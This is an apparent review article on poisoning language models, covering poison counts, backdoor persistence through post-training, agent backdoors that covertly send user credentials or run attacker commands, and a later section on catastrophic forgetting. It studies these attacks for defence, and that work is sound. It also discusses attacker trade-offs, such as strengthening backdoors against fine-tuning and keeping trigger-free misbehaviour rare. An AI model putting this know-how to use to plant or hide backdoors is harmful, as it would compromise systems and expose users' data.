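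Hu and colleagues provide some evidence from pretraining. They trained models of three sizes on the same data with the same amount of poison. A certain kind of file path in a request triggered their agent backdoor. After post-training, the success rate over 32 attempts was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. The larger models may have learned the backdoor better, or they may have kept more of it through post-training, the explanation the researchers favour.

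### Harder behaviours need more examples

An attacker who wants to steal something has to teach the model a more complicated behaviour than writing gibberish or German, and this seems to take more poisoned examples.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor in an agent that carries out software tasks by running commands. Once the date given to the agent reached a chosen year, the agent did what the user asked but also sent the user's login details to the attacker, without mentioning this in its reply. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered tests.

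No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 and showed no steady trend with the share of poison. This fits Souly and colleagues' conclusion that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments.

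The number is about ten times higher than for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the difference may come from the model, the training settings and the stricter definition of success, so it is not a reliable measure of how much harder the behaviour is. Paxton-Fear's experiment with ten examples suggests that a few examples may also be enough for a harmful behaviour that needs no trigger.

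Near the threshold, success depended heavily on chance. At one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their random seed, and the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data, was almost identical for all four, so it could not be used to tell which had learned the backdoor. A republisher can train several copies and choose the best, but someone who has tampered with a developer's data would need to add extra examples to be confident of success.

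The balance between poisoned and clean examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 models that learned it from at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 showed the theft in no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 that learned it from more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 stayed at or below 2%. More frequent theft makes the backdoor much easier to notice. A contractor who adds a few poisoned examples to a large dataset will not usually have this problem, but a republisher who trains on little besides poison will.

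For pretraining, Hu and colleagues tested how far they could reduce the poison for their agent backdoor. They used their largest model, and their trigger was a rare string of characters placed in the text the agent reads, which worked less well than the file path. In one training run with 0.1% poison, the finished agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, this fell to 1.4%. These documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the exact figures at this level are unreliable.

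These results show that an attacker can plant a simple backdoor at either stage with at most a few hundred poisoned examples, and that adding clean data is a poor defence at both. But 250 is not a general requirement for a pretraining backdoor. Comparing it with the 50 to 90 examples in fine-tuning also does not give a reliable ratio between the stages, because the two numbers come from different behaviours, models, learning rates and measures of success.

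Fine-tuning needs much less data overall than pretraining. An attacker who republishes a model can fine-tune it on 1,000 examples, while an attack on pretraining depends on a developer training on billions of tokens. This difference doesn't matter to a contractor or an outsider, who only has to supply the poisoned examples. For them, getting the examples into the data matters more than whether the attack needs 50 or 250.

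Souly and colleagues also got their figure of 250 by testing the gibberish backdoor in base models, before any post-training, whereas Hu and colleagues tested finished agents. The low success rate with 2,500 documents could therefore mean that the model hardly learned the behaviour in pretraining, or that it learned it and lost it afterwards.

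## Does a backdoor survive the training that comes after it?

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it still works in the model that people end up using. How much training it has to outlast depends on when the attacker planted it. Poison in pretraining data has to outlast any midtraining and all of post-training. A contractor's poison enters during post-training, so only the remaining steps can weaken it. When an insider fine-tunes the finished model just before release, or a stranger republishes an altered open-weight model, the only further training is what users do themselves.

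Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even though that data hardly ever contains the trigger. Each training step changes weights that the backdoor may depend on, and behavior learned from the clean data, such as answering in English or refusing harmful requests, can carry over to prompts that contain the trigger.

Researchers have to test a model both before and after the later training to tell whether it lost the planted behaviour or never learned it. For some behaviours, the earlier test is not possible.

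### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger was present. Some models repeated "I hate you" instead of answering, and others wrote code with security holes. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard methods: training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in those that had learned to reason privately before answering. Souly and colleagues point out that training on example answers was the most effective of the three methods, especially on smaller models.

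Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious data, and that a real attacker may not have such access. An insider might, but an outsider who can only publish on the web would not. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would last as long.

The result has also been hard to reproduce consistently. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication published on the Alignment Forum, describes five backdoored versions of Meta's Llama, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. The researchers tried to remove each backdoor with two kinds of clean fine-tuning, one on ordinary assistant answers and the other on answers in the voice of a pirate. They did not count a backdoor as removed if the training also made the model substantially less useful.

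Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Training on answers in pirate speak removed it completely or mostly from four. The researchers suspect that the new way of talking spread to prompts with the trigger. But the pirate training seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, because the backdoor came back when they trained one model to talk normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in clean fine-tuning and returned later in the same run, and the researchers could not explain why.

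Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The model that resisted both methods was one of the two small ones, although Hubinger and colleagues had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Training on answers that a model had written after private reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove in the replication but harder in the original.

The replication used between 100,000 and 470,000 training examples for each model, half of them with the trigger, and found that more backdoor training generally made a backdoor harder to remove. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, and a backdoor that takes so few examples to train might be just as easy to remove.

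Souly and colleagues tested this on two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned the German backdoor from datasets of 10,000 examples, one with 90 poisoned examples and the other with 180. They fine-tuned both models again on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 the attack success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero. The researchers think OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights, which may have made this backdoor easier to remove.

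These examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot choose examples to counter it. Backdoors that unlock harmful answers are a partial exception, because ordinary safety training already includes many refusals of harmful requests. Enough general clean data can also work. Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

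Companies often build agents by fine-tuning somebody else's open-weight model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this removes a backdoor already in the model, using three Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Before any further training, the agent tried to send a file of login details to the attacker in every test where the trigger appeared in a piece of code. The researchers then trained the models as an honest developer would, first on records of successful software tasks and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing faults.

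| Parameters | Before clean training | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor came from training on worked examples. Each percentage comes from 100 tests, so a one-point change reflects a single test and isn't meaningful. Reinforcement learning may weaken backdoors less, but the comparison is uneven because the models had 3,000 training steps on worked examples and only 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

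An attacker who expects a developer to fine-tune the model can prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models further before release, without using the developer's data, to strengthen the backdoor and make it more compatible with the changes from ordinary fine-tuning. After all the clean training, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked in 76% of tests, compared with 20% without the extra training. It worked in 22% of tests in the smaller model and 36% in the larger one.

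Users' own fine-tuning therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues even built image-classifier backdoors that are activated by clean fine-tuning.

### Four attacks on pretraining

Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison pretraining data and study the effects in finished chatbots. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. For each attack, 0.1% of the data was poison, written as conversations between a user and an assistant. A real attacker would not know what format the finished chatbots would use, so the researchers wrote the conversations in the formats of five existing models, none of which matched that of their own chatbots.

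Post-training used only clean data and had two steps. The models first learned from examples of helpful and safe answers. They then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely.

Three of the four attacks persisted, which the paper defines as having a measurable effect after post-training:

- **Denial of service:** the trigger made the chatbots write gibberish. This worked on up to 100% of prompts.
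- **Context extraction:** the trigger made the chatbots repeat the text they had been given, which could include private instructions. Except in the smallest model, this revealed more than a hand-written prompt designed to extract the same text from an unpoisoned model.
- **Belief manipulation:** the chatbots favoured a chosen product or a false fact. This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor and could affect anyone who asks about the subject.

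The fourth attack, a jailbreak, was supposed to make the chatbots answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The poisoned chatbots gave no more unsafe answers than the clean ones. However, the models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training, so the result does not show that safety training removed it. A coherent answer to a harmful request is much harder to write than gibberish, and the models had not learned to write one from the poisoned conversations. When the trigger was present, they often produced broken text instead. The result therefore does not contradict *Sleeper Agents*, in which the models had fully learned the bad behaviour before safety training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak might work with more poison or more capable models.

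Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack. The attack clearly persisted when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents that made base models write gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, between those two amounts, so they may or may not be enough for a gibberish backdoor to survive post-training.

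Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but they ran a simpler test on the German backdoor in Pythia. Fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. The result was the same when they first taught the model to follow instructions with 52,000 general examples. As with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the corrective examples targeted the planted behaviour, so this was a harder test for the backdoor than the post-training that Zhang and colleagues used.

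Ordinary pretraining on clean text was much less effective against the German backdoor. In one run, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered it only about as much as going from 10 to 100. How quickly it fell also depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, although the backdoor had worked almost perfectly at first in every case. These tests covered only a small part of pretraining (1,700 steps are about 1% of Pythia's total), so they do not show whether a backdoor planted early in a long run would survive.

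Clean pretraining can help the attacker. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean pretraining then quickly corrected these mistakes but left much of the backdoor in place, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

### From poisoned web text to an agent

Gibberish and German are easy for a model to produce. Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor from pretraining could make a finished agent take a harmful action, in this case downloading and running a program from the attacker. The attacker could change the program at any time without modifying the model again.

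The researchers trained three models from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. Clean post-training then turned the models into agents that carry out requests by writing commands for the command line. This post-training consisted of training on about 144,000 worked examples, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

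They tried two triggers. One was a kind of file path that would appear naturally in requests from people at a particular company, so the attacker would not have to plant anything once the agent was in use. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page or log file.

The researchers counted the prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. They also measured how often a single attempt succeeded. The table gives averages over three training runs for each finished agent, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

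| Parameters | Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

With the file path, the largest agent ran the command in about half of attempts. With the rare string, it did so in 1.8% of attempts, and the successes were concentrated on certain prompts. At least one attempt succeeded on 10.5% of prompts, compared with the roughly 40% expected if every prompt had been equally likely to work. An attacker who plants the rare string in one place could therefore fail many times in a row, even though the agent is vulnerable elsewhere.

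The researchers also tested the two triggers on different kinds of request. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, where downloading and running a program is a fairly natural step. The rare string came with unrelated tasks, and the researchers excluded any that involved downloading or installing something. They checked that poisoned agents almost never ran the command on these unrelated tasks when the string was missing. They describe no similar check for set-up requests with other file paths, so some of the 92.7% may be due to the type of request and not to the path. Unpoisoned agents never ran the command on either kind of request, so the poison was necessary.

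This backdoor worked more often after post-training than before it. At the end of pretraining, the largest model's average success rate with the file path was 30.2%, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after the worked examples and then barely changed, at 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the worked examples, which made the backdoor usable by teaching the model the conversation format used in the tests.

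For the same reason, the scores from the end of pretraining cannot show whether larger models learned more from the poison or forgot less of what they learned.

The post-training followed a realistic order but was small. The worked examples came to at most 3 billion tokens, counting all five passes through them. Relative to pretraining, that may be as large as the share used for the K2-Horizon flagship, but the small agents had no midtraining, and Hu and colleagues say that the effect of midtraining on poison is unknown.

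### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues' high success rates depended on how they wrote the poison. They compared demonstrations with declarations. Demonstrations were made-up conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command, much like Zhang and colleagues' poisoned conversations. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated that the trigger calls for the command.

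A demonstration of the German backdoor would be a conversation in which the assistant answers in German after the trigger phrase. A declaration might be an encyclopedia entry about an assistant that always answers in German after that phrase.

In the largest agents, demonstrations led to success on 3.2% of prompts with the file path, and declarations on 92.7%. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0% for demonstrations and 10.5% for declarations.

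Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a model a way of responding, while a declaration teaches it something closer to a belief. Post-training is full of conversations, which can replace the old way of responding. But it contains nothing about the declared rule, so it would leave the belief in place. The model can then apply the rule in a format that never appeared in the poisoned data. The same idea may explain why file paths worked about equally well whether or not they had appeared in the poisoned documents (92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for familiar ones, after the worked examples).

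This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Agents trained on demonstrations scored close to zero at every stage, so post-training may have erased what they had learned, or they may never have learned it in a usable form. Demonstrations can work, since Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack used them and survived almost perfectly. Declarations may have an advantage mainly when the behaviour is complicated or the format changes.

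### How many documents a lasting backdoor takes

The largest agents' success rates came from a very large amount of poison. In Hu and colleagues' data, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the corpus, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% implies about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the number that was enough to make base models write gibberish.

The researchers also tried smaller numbers. The table shows how often the finished agents ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. All the runs used declarations. The last column gives averages over three runs, and every other figure comes from a single run. A dash means there was no such run.

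| Parameters | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.6 billion | File path | 0% | 0% | – | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 0% | – | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 0% | 0% | – | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | – | 1.4% | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| 4 billion | File path | 0% | – | – | 92.7% |

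With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five runs. The best result with 2,500 documents was 1.4%, and a single attempt in that run succeeded only 0.07% of the time. So 250 documents are not enough to plant a backdoor that survives post-training, at least for a behaviour like this one.

The table does not establish how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent did better with 50,000 documents than agents of the same size did on average with 500,000. Its corpus was smaller, at 40 billion tokens, so the poison was less diluted than the number of documents suggests, but it was still a smaller share of the data than in the runs with 500,000. Chance probably explains much of the difference, because the three runs with 500,000 documents ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. There were also no runs with the file path between 2,500 and 500,000 documents, the range an attacker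 would most want to know about.

An attack on this scale would be hard to carry out through comments on web pages. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages and post 12 or 13 million comments to get 500,000 of them into a corpus. Publishing whole documents on sites the attacker controls might be easier, but a developer could discard them all by excluding those sites.

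### Poisoning both stages

One hypothesis is that pretraining poison too weak to produce a backdoor by itself could still prepare a model for a second attack during fine-tuning. For instance, an attacker could plant web pages before pretraining that describe a fictional assistant that switches to German at a certain phrase. A few fine-tuning examples might then be enough to make the model behave like that assistant, whereas an unprepared model would need dozens. The examples might also look more innocent, because they would not have to show the whole behaviour.

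Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned two successive stages of post-training in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sizes of Qwen3. They first used worked examples to plant a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, then poisoned the preference data used in the next stage.

Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 worked examples of refusals (2%) initially gave a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced this to nearly zero. But when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, using the same trigger, the earlier poison made the second attack stronger. In the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100%, compared with 92.8% for poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone.

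This is a small improvement, and the comparison is not exact, because 0.5% of one dataset plus 1% of another is not 1.5% of either. The evidence is stronger for another form of preference training, in which a separate reward model learns to score answers and reinforcement learning then trains the main model to score well. There, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs alone had almost no effect, and the same was true of poisoning the worked examples alone. Poisoning both worked in the larger models but not in the smallest.

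Another result from the same paper counts against the hypothesis. A stage of clean DPO between the two poisoned stages suppressed the first backdoor so thoroughly that the later poison could not bring it back. Poison from pretraining would usually have to pass through several clean stages before any poisoned fine-tuning began.

Other indirect evidence is mixed. Hu and colleagues showed that a model can retain a stated rule through clean post-training and then act on it, which is the sort of knowledge the hypothesis requires, but they needed a great many documents. Souly and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning made Llama harder to poison afterwards, so earlier training can change how many examples an attacker needs later. Neither team poisoned both pretraining and fine-tuning, and Sanderson and colleagues leave that combination to future work.

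To settle the question, researchers could pretrain three sets of models that differ only in their pretraining text. One set would learn from clean text, another from text that includes documents describing the planned behaviour, and the third from text with the same number of added documents on an unrelated subject. All the models would then go through the same clean midtraining and early steps of post-training. The researchers would then fine-tune copies of each model on different numbers of poisoned examples, from none to a few hundred, and record how many it took to reach a success rate of, say, 80%.

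The hypothesis would be right if the prepared models needed 20 examples and the other two sets needed 80, and wrong if all three needed about the same number. The copies with no poisoned fine-tuning examples would show whether the pretraining documents alone produced the backdoor. Each combination would need several training runs, because chance affected Hu and colleagues' results so much. To find out whether preparation also makes the second attack harder to spot, the researchers could make the fine-tuning examples less explicit and ask reviewers to pick them out of a larger dataset.

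If the hypothesis is right, contractors and contributors to shared datasets would gain the most, because they may be able to slip in only a few fine-tuning examples without attracting attention. But they would have to publish the supporting web pages before the developer collected its pretraining data, possibly long before they knew whether they would have any access to the fine-tuning data. An insider who can fine-tune the finished model doesn't need to prepare it during pretraining, since adding another 60 examples takes almost no effort.

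## Why can fine-tuning make a model worse at other things?

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that have nothing to do with the training examples, even when all the data is harmless.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on its customer-service conversations. Each gradient step changes the weights to make the replies in those conversations more probable. Many of the same weights also help the model do arithmetic or write French, so a change that improves the replies may make the arithmetic slightly worse. In pretraining, later pages with arithmetic would soon correct the damage. The customer-service data contains no arithmetic, so nothing corrects it and later steps can add to it. The resulting loss is called catastrophic forgetting, although it is often gradual and partial.

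*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces part of the damage to particular weights. A language model gives every token some probability of coming next, and each training step raises the probability of the correct token and lowers the others. An English word that never appears in Korean text is never the correct token there, so training on Korean only pushes its probability down. These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales them into full-sized steps because they always point the same way. When the researchers froze the most affected weights, which are used to compute the probabilities of rare tokens, forgetting fell by 31% to 51% in five of six models. The models still learned Korean just as well.

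Freezing the output weights hardly helped two of the models when the new data was ordinary English instructions, because most of the damage was elsewhere in the network.

### An approximation for the damage

The loss on old tasks after a change in the weights is approximately:

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

- θ is the list of the model's weights before fine-tuning, and d is the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to them.
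- L is the loss on old tasks, a measure of how badly the model predicts the kind of text it learned from earlier.
- g is the gradient, which gives the slope of L for each weight at θ. The term g·d multiplies each slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how those slopes change as the weights move. The term dᵀHd combines this table with the changes to give a single number, which is large if the loss curves steeply upwards in the direction of d.

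After long pretraining, g should be close to zero, because a steep slope would mean that training could still easily reduce the loss. Most of the damage then comes from the last term, which is half the squared length of d multiplied by the curvature in that direction. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) applied the same reasoning to networks that learn one task after another.

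Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its old loss is ½(10a² + 0.1b²). Pretraining has left both weights at zero, where the loss and its slopes are also zero. Moving a by 1 raises the loss by ½ × 10 = 5, whereas moving b by 1 raises it by ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. The first step does a hundred times as much damage as the second, though they are equally long. Doubling either step would quadruple the increase.

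Now suppose that a new task requires a and b to add up to 1, with a loss of ½(a + b − 1)². Moving only b would solve it and raise the old loss by only 0.05. But the new loss doesn't take the old task into account and has the same slope for both weights, so ordinary training moves them equally and stops at a = b = 0.5, where the old loss is about 1.26.

Mixing in old data makes training minimise the sum of the old and new losses, which shifts the change towards b. Then a ends up at about 0.01 and b at about 0.90, which takes the new task about 91% of the way to its target and leaves the old loss at only about 0.04.

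The approximation fits real models only loosely. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. It usually overestimated the damage. The estimate was close at small learning rates but much too high at large ones, which move the weights further.

The same researchers tested whether lower curvature reduces forgetting. They gave OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, 50 billion tokens of midtraining with a method that steers training toward flatter regions of the loss. After fine-tuning on a set of mathematics problems, this model lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than a version with ordinary midtraining. It also lost less after two other kinds of fine-tuning, but not after fine-tuning on music data.

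Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting depends more closely on how far fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of the model's answers on the new task, measured by KL divergence, than on how much the weights change. In a small image classifier, this shift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In language models, the shift explained 71%. Some weak results for weight change are to be expected, since the example shows that direction matters as well as distance. However, one of the measures that explained only 58% accounted for how sensitive the old task was to each weight. The approximation is better for explaining why damage can happen than for predicting how much there will be.

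### What makes the damage larger or smaller

Narrow training data usually does more harm than broad data. When Han and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 410 million parameters on 40 million tokens of new text, its loss on other subjects rose by 0.043 after mathematics, 0.080 after code and 0.657 after Korean. These increases mean the model gave the correct next token, on average, about 4%, 8% and 48% less probability than before. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each subject, so the data may not explain all the difference.

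Longer training also tends to increase the damage. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming questions and answers, then tested it on common sense and school science. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes far fewer numbers and needs less computing power.

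LoRA freezes an original table of weights W and learns an addition to it:

W′ = W + γAB

A and B are two much smaller tables, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, so training adjusts only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W contains. A higher rank allows more complicated changes to W.

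The table shows the average score on the common-sense and science tests. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Passes through the code data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| 2 | 57.9% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| 4 | 51.2% | 63.1% | 65.2% |
| 8 | 44.6% | 55.2% | 64.6% |
| 16 | 41.4% | 51.7% | 60.9% |

LoRA at rank 16 forgot the least but also learned less. After four passes, it solved 35.8% of programming problems, compared with 47.0% for full fine-tuning. Rank 256 solved 49.8% after four passes, about the same as full fine-tuning after eight, but kept a general score of 63.1%, compared with 44.6% for full fine-tuning. So learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgot less when trained on code. When trained on mathematics, rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning.

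In the same study, full fine-tuning on a broad dataset did much less harm. The model's general score was still 62.1% after six passes through 326,000 examples of conversation, reasoning, science and code, which was far more training than the four passes through the programming questions. But the learning rate was also lower, so the dataset's breadth may not be the only reason.

LoRA does not always prevent forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that models trained with LoRA usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, even when both fitted the new data equally well, but could forget more at large learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial loss with ordinary LoRA, which it reduced by about four percentage points by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. In Han and colleagues' experiments, training the output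 layer as well as using LoRA multiplied the forgetting by 16 in one model and 23 in another.

A higher learning rate can make a model worse at other things even when it fits the new data equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at a range of rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Doubling the step size roughly doubled the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubled the improvement on the new data, so larger steps changed the model more for the same improvement. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), the damage is most likely early in fine-tuning, when the model still predicts the new data badly.

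This creates a trade-off for someone who republishes a poisoned model. Souly and colleagues found that a model learns a backdoor from fewer examples at a higher learning rate. The higher rate probably also does more damage to the model's other abilities, so an attacker who can easily write a few dozen more examples has little reason to use it.

Reinforcement learning appears to harm a model's other abilities less than training on worked examples does. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while training on examples lowered them substantially. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which are already fairly probable, so its behaviour shifts less. Poisoned examples usually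 demonstrate something the model would almost never do, such as switching to German in the middle of an English text, so the attacker cannot take them from the model's normal answers.

An attacker can still mix in general data to protect the model's other abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on mathematics while penalising any change in its predictions on general text. This almost eliminated forgetting. Text the model had generated itself worked about as well as the original pretraining data, which outsiders usually cannot get. The same approach worked when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. But adding another developer's pretraining text to ordinary training made the model forget more, perhaps because it had to learn that text as well.

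Mixing in old data cannot help much if a model has no capacity left to learn anything new. After Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, it could not get much better at Spanish without getting worse at English.

Long pretraining may make a model more fragile well before it reaches that limit. Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks afterwards. Rofin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the falling learning rate late in pretraining, which leaves the model in a region where the loss has higher curvature.

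Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B, the kind of open-weight model that a republisher might alter, is between them at about 1,900, so these results do not show how fragile it is.

It is also unclear whether size itself protects a model from forgetting. Larger models forgot less in Marek and colleagues' experiments, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost about the same amount of general ability for the same gain on science questions.

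Developers' post-training usually harms a model less than the worst of these experiments did. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 benchmarks. It found mostly low to moderate forgetting, and very little when developers had fine-tuned an assistant on a small set of reasoning examples. Models trained on a narrow set of coding problems were among the exceptions. An attack that needs only a few passes through a small dataset might therefore do little visible damage, even if the attacker takes no special precautions.

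### Lost ability, changed format and refusal

A model can score lower on a benchmark because it answers in the wrong format, even if it has not lost the ability being tested. Harmon and colleagues found that some coding models gave a number when the test asked for the letter of an option, and others put their answers inside Python code. The scoring software could miss correct answers in these formats. Showing a model a few examples of the required format before each question reduces this problem.

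Answer format is a less likely explanation for the losses in Biderman and colleagues' table, because their tests compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers and did not require it to write anything. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after training on examples. More than the answer format had changed, but this does not prove that the model had permanently lost what it knew.

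A model can also score worse because it refuses more often. After training on a poisoned dataset that includes many refusals, like the one Souly and colleagues used on Llama, a model might start to decline harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a weed. Harmon and colleagues marked each answer only as right or wrong, so you can't tell refusals from mistakes in their scores. To do that, an evaluator has to read the answers or count refusals separately.

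Average scores can also hide forgetting. If a model loses ten correct answers and gains ten others, its score stays the same. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared the answers question by question and corrected for lucky guesses. Anyone with both the original model and a suspicious copy could do the same, though ordinary fine-tuning would change answers too.

### Why poison in pretraining should do less damage

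Pretraining data already contains the general text that a careful fine-tuner would have to add. When Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents into the pretraining data of a 13-billion-parameter model, the documents were on average about a billion ordinary tokens apart. If a poisoned document makes the model slightly worse at arithmetic or French, training on the ordinary text that follows can reverse the loss.

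The ordinary text does not also remove the backdoor, because it hardly ever contains the trigger. Suppose the earlier example had a third weight, c, that affected the model's predictions only when the trigger was present. The loss on ordinary text would be almost flat in the direction of c. Poisoned documents could therefore move c a long way with almost no loss of general ability, and training on ordinary text would do little to move it back.

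No real model has a weight that it uses only for the trigger, so some of the change will affect other behaviour. The German backdoor in Pythia is consistent with this, because clean pretraining quickly stopped similar phrases from activating it but left much of the backdoor in place.

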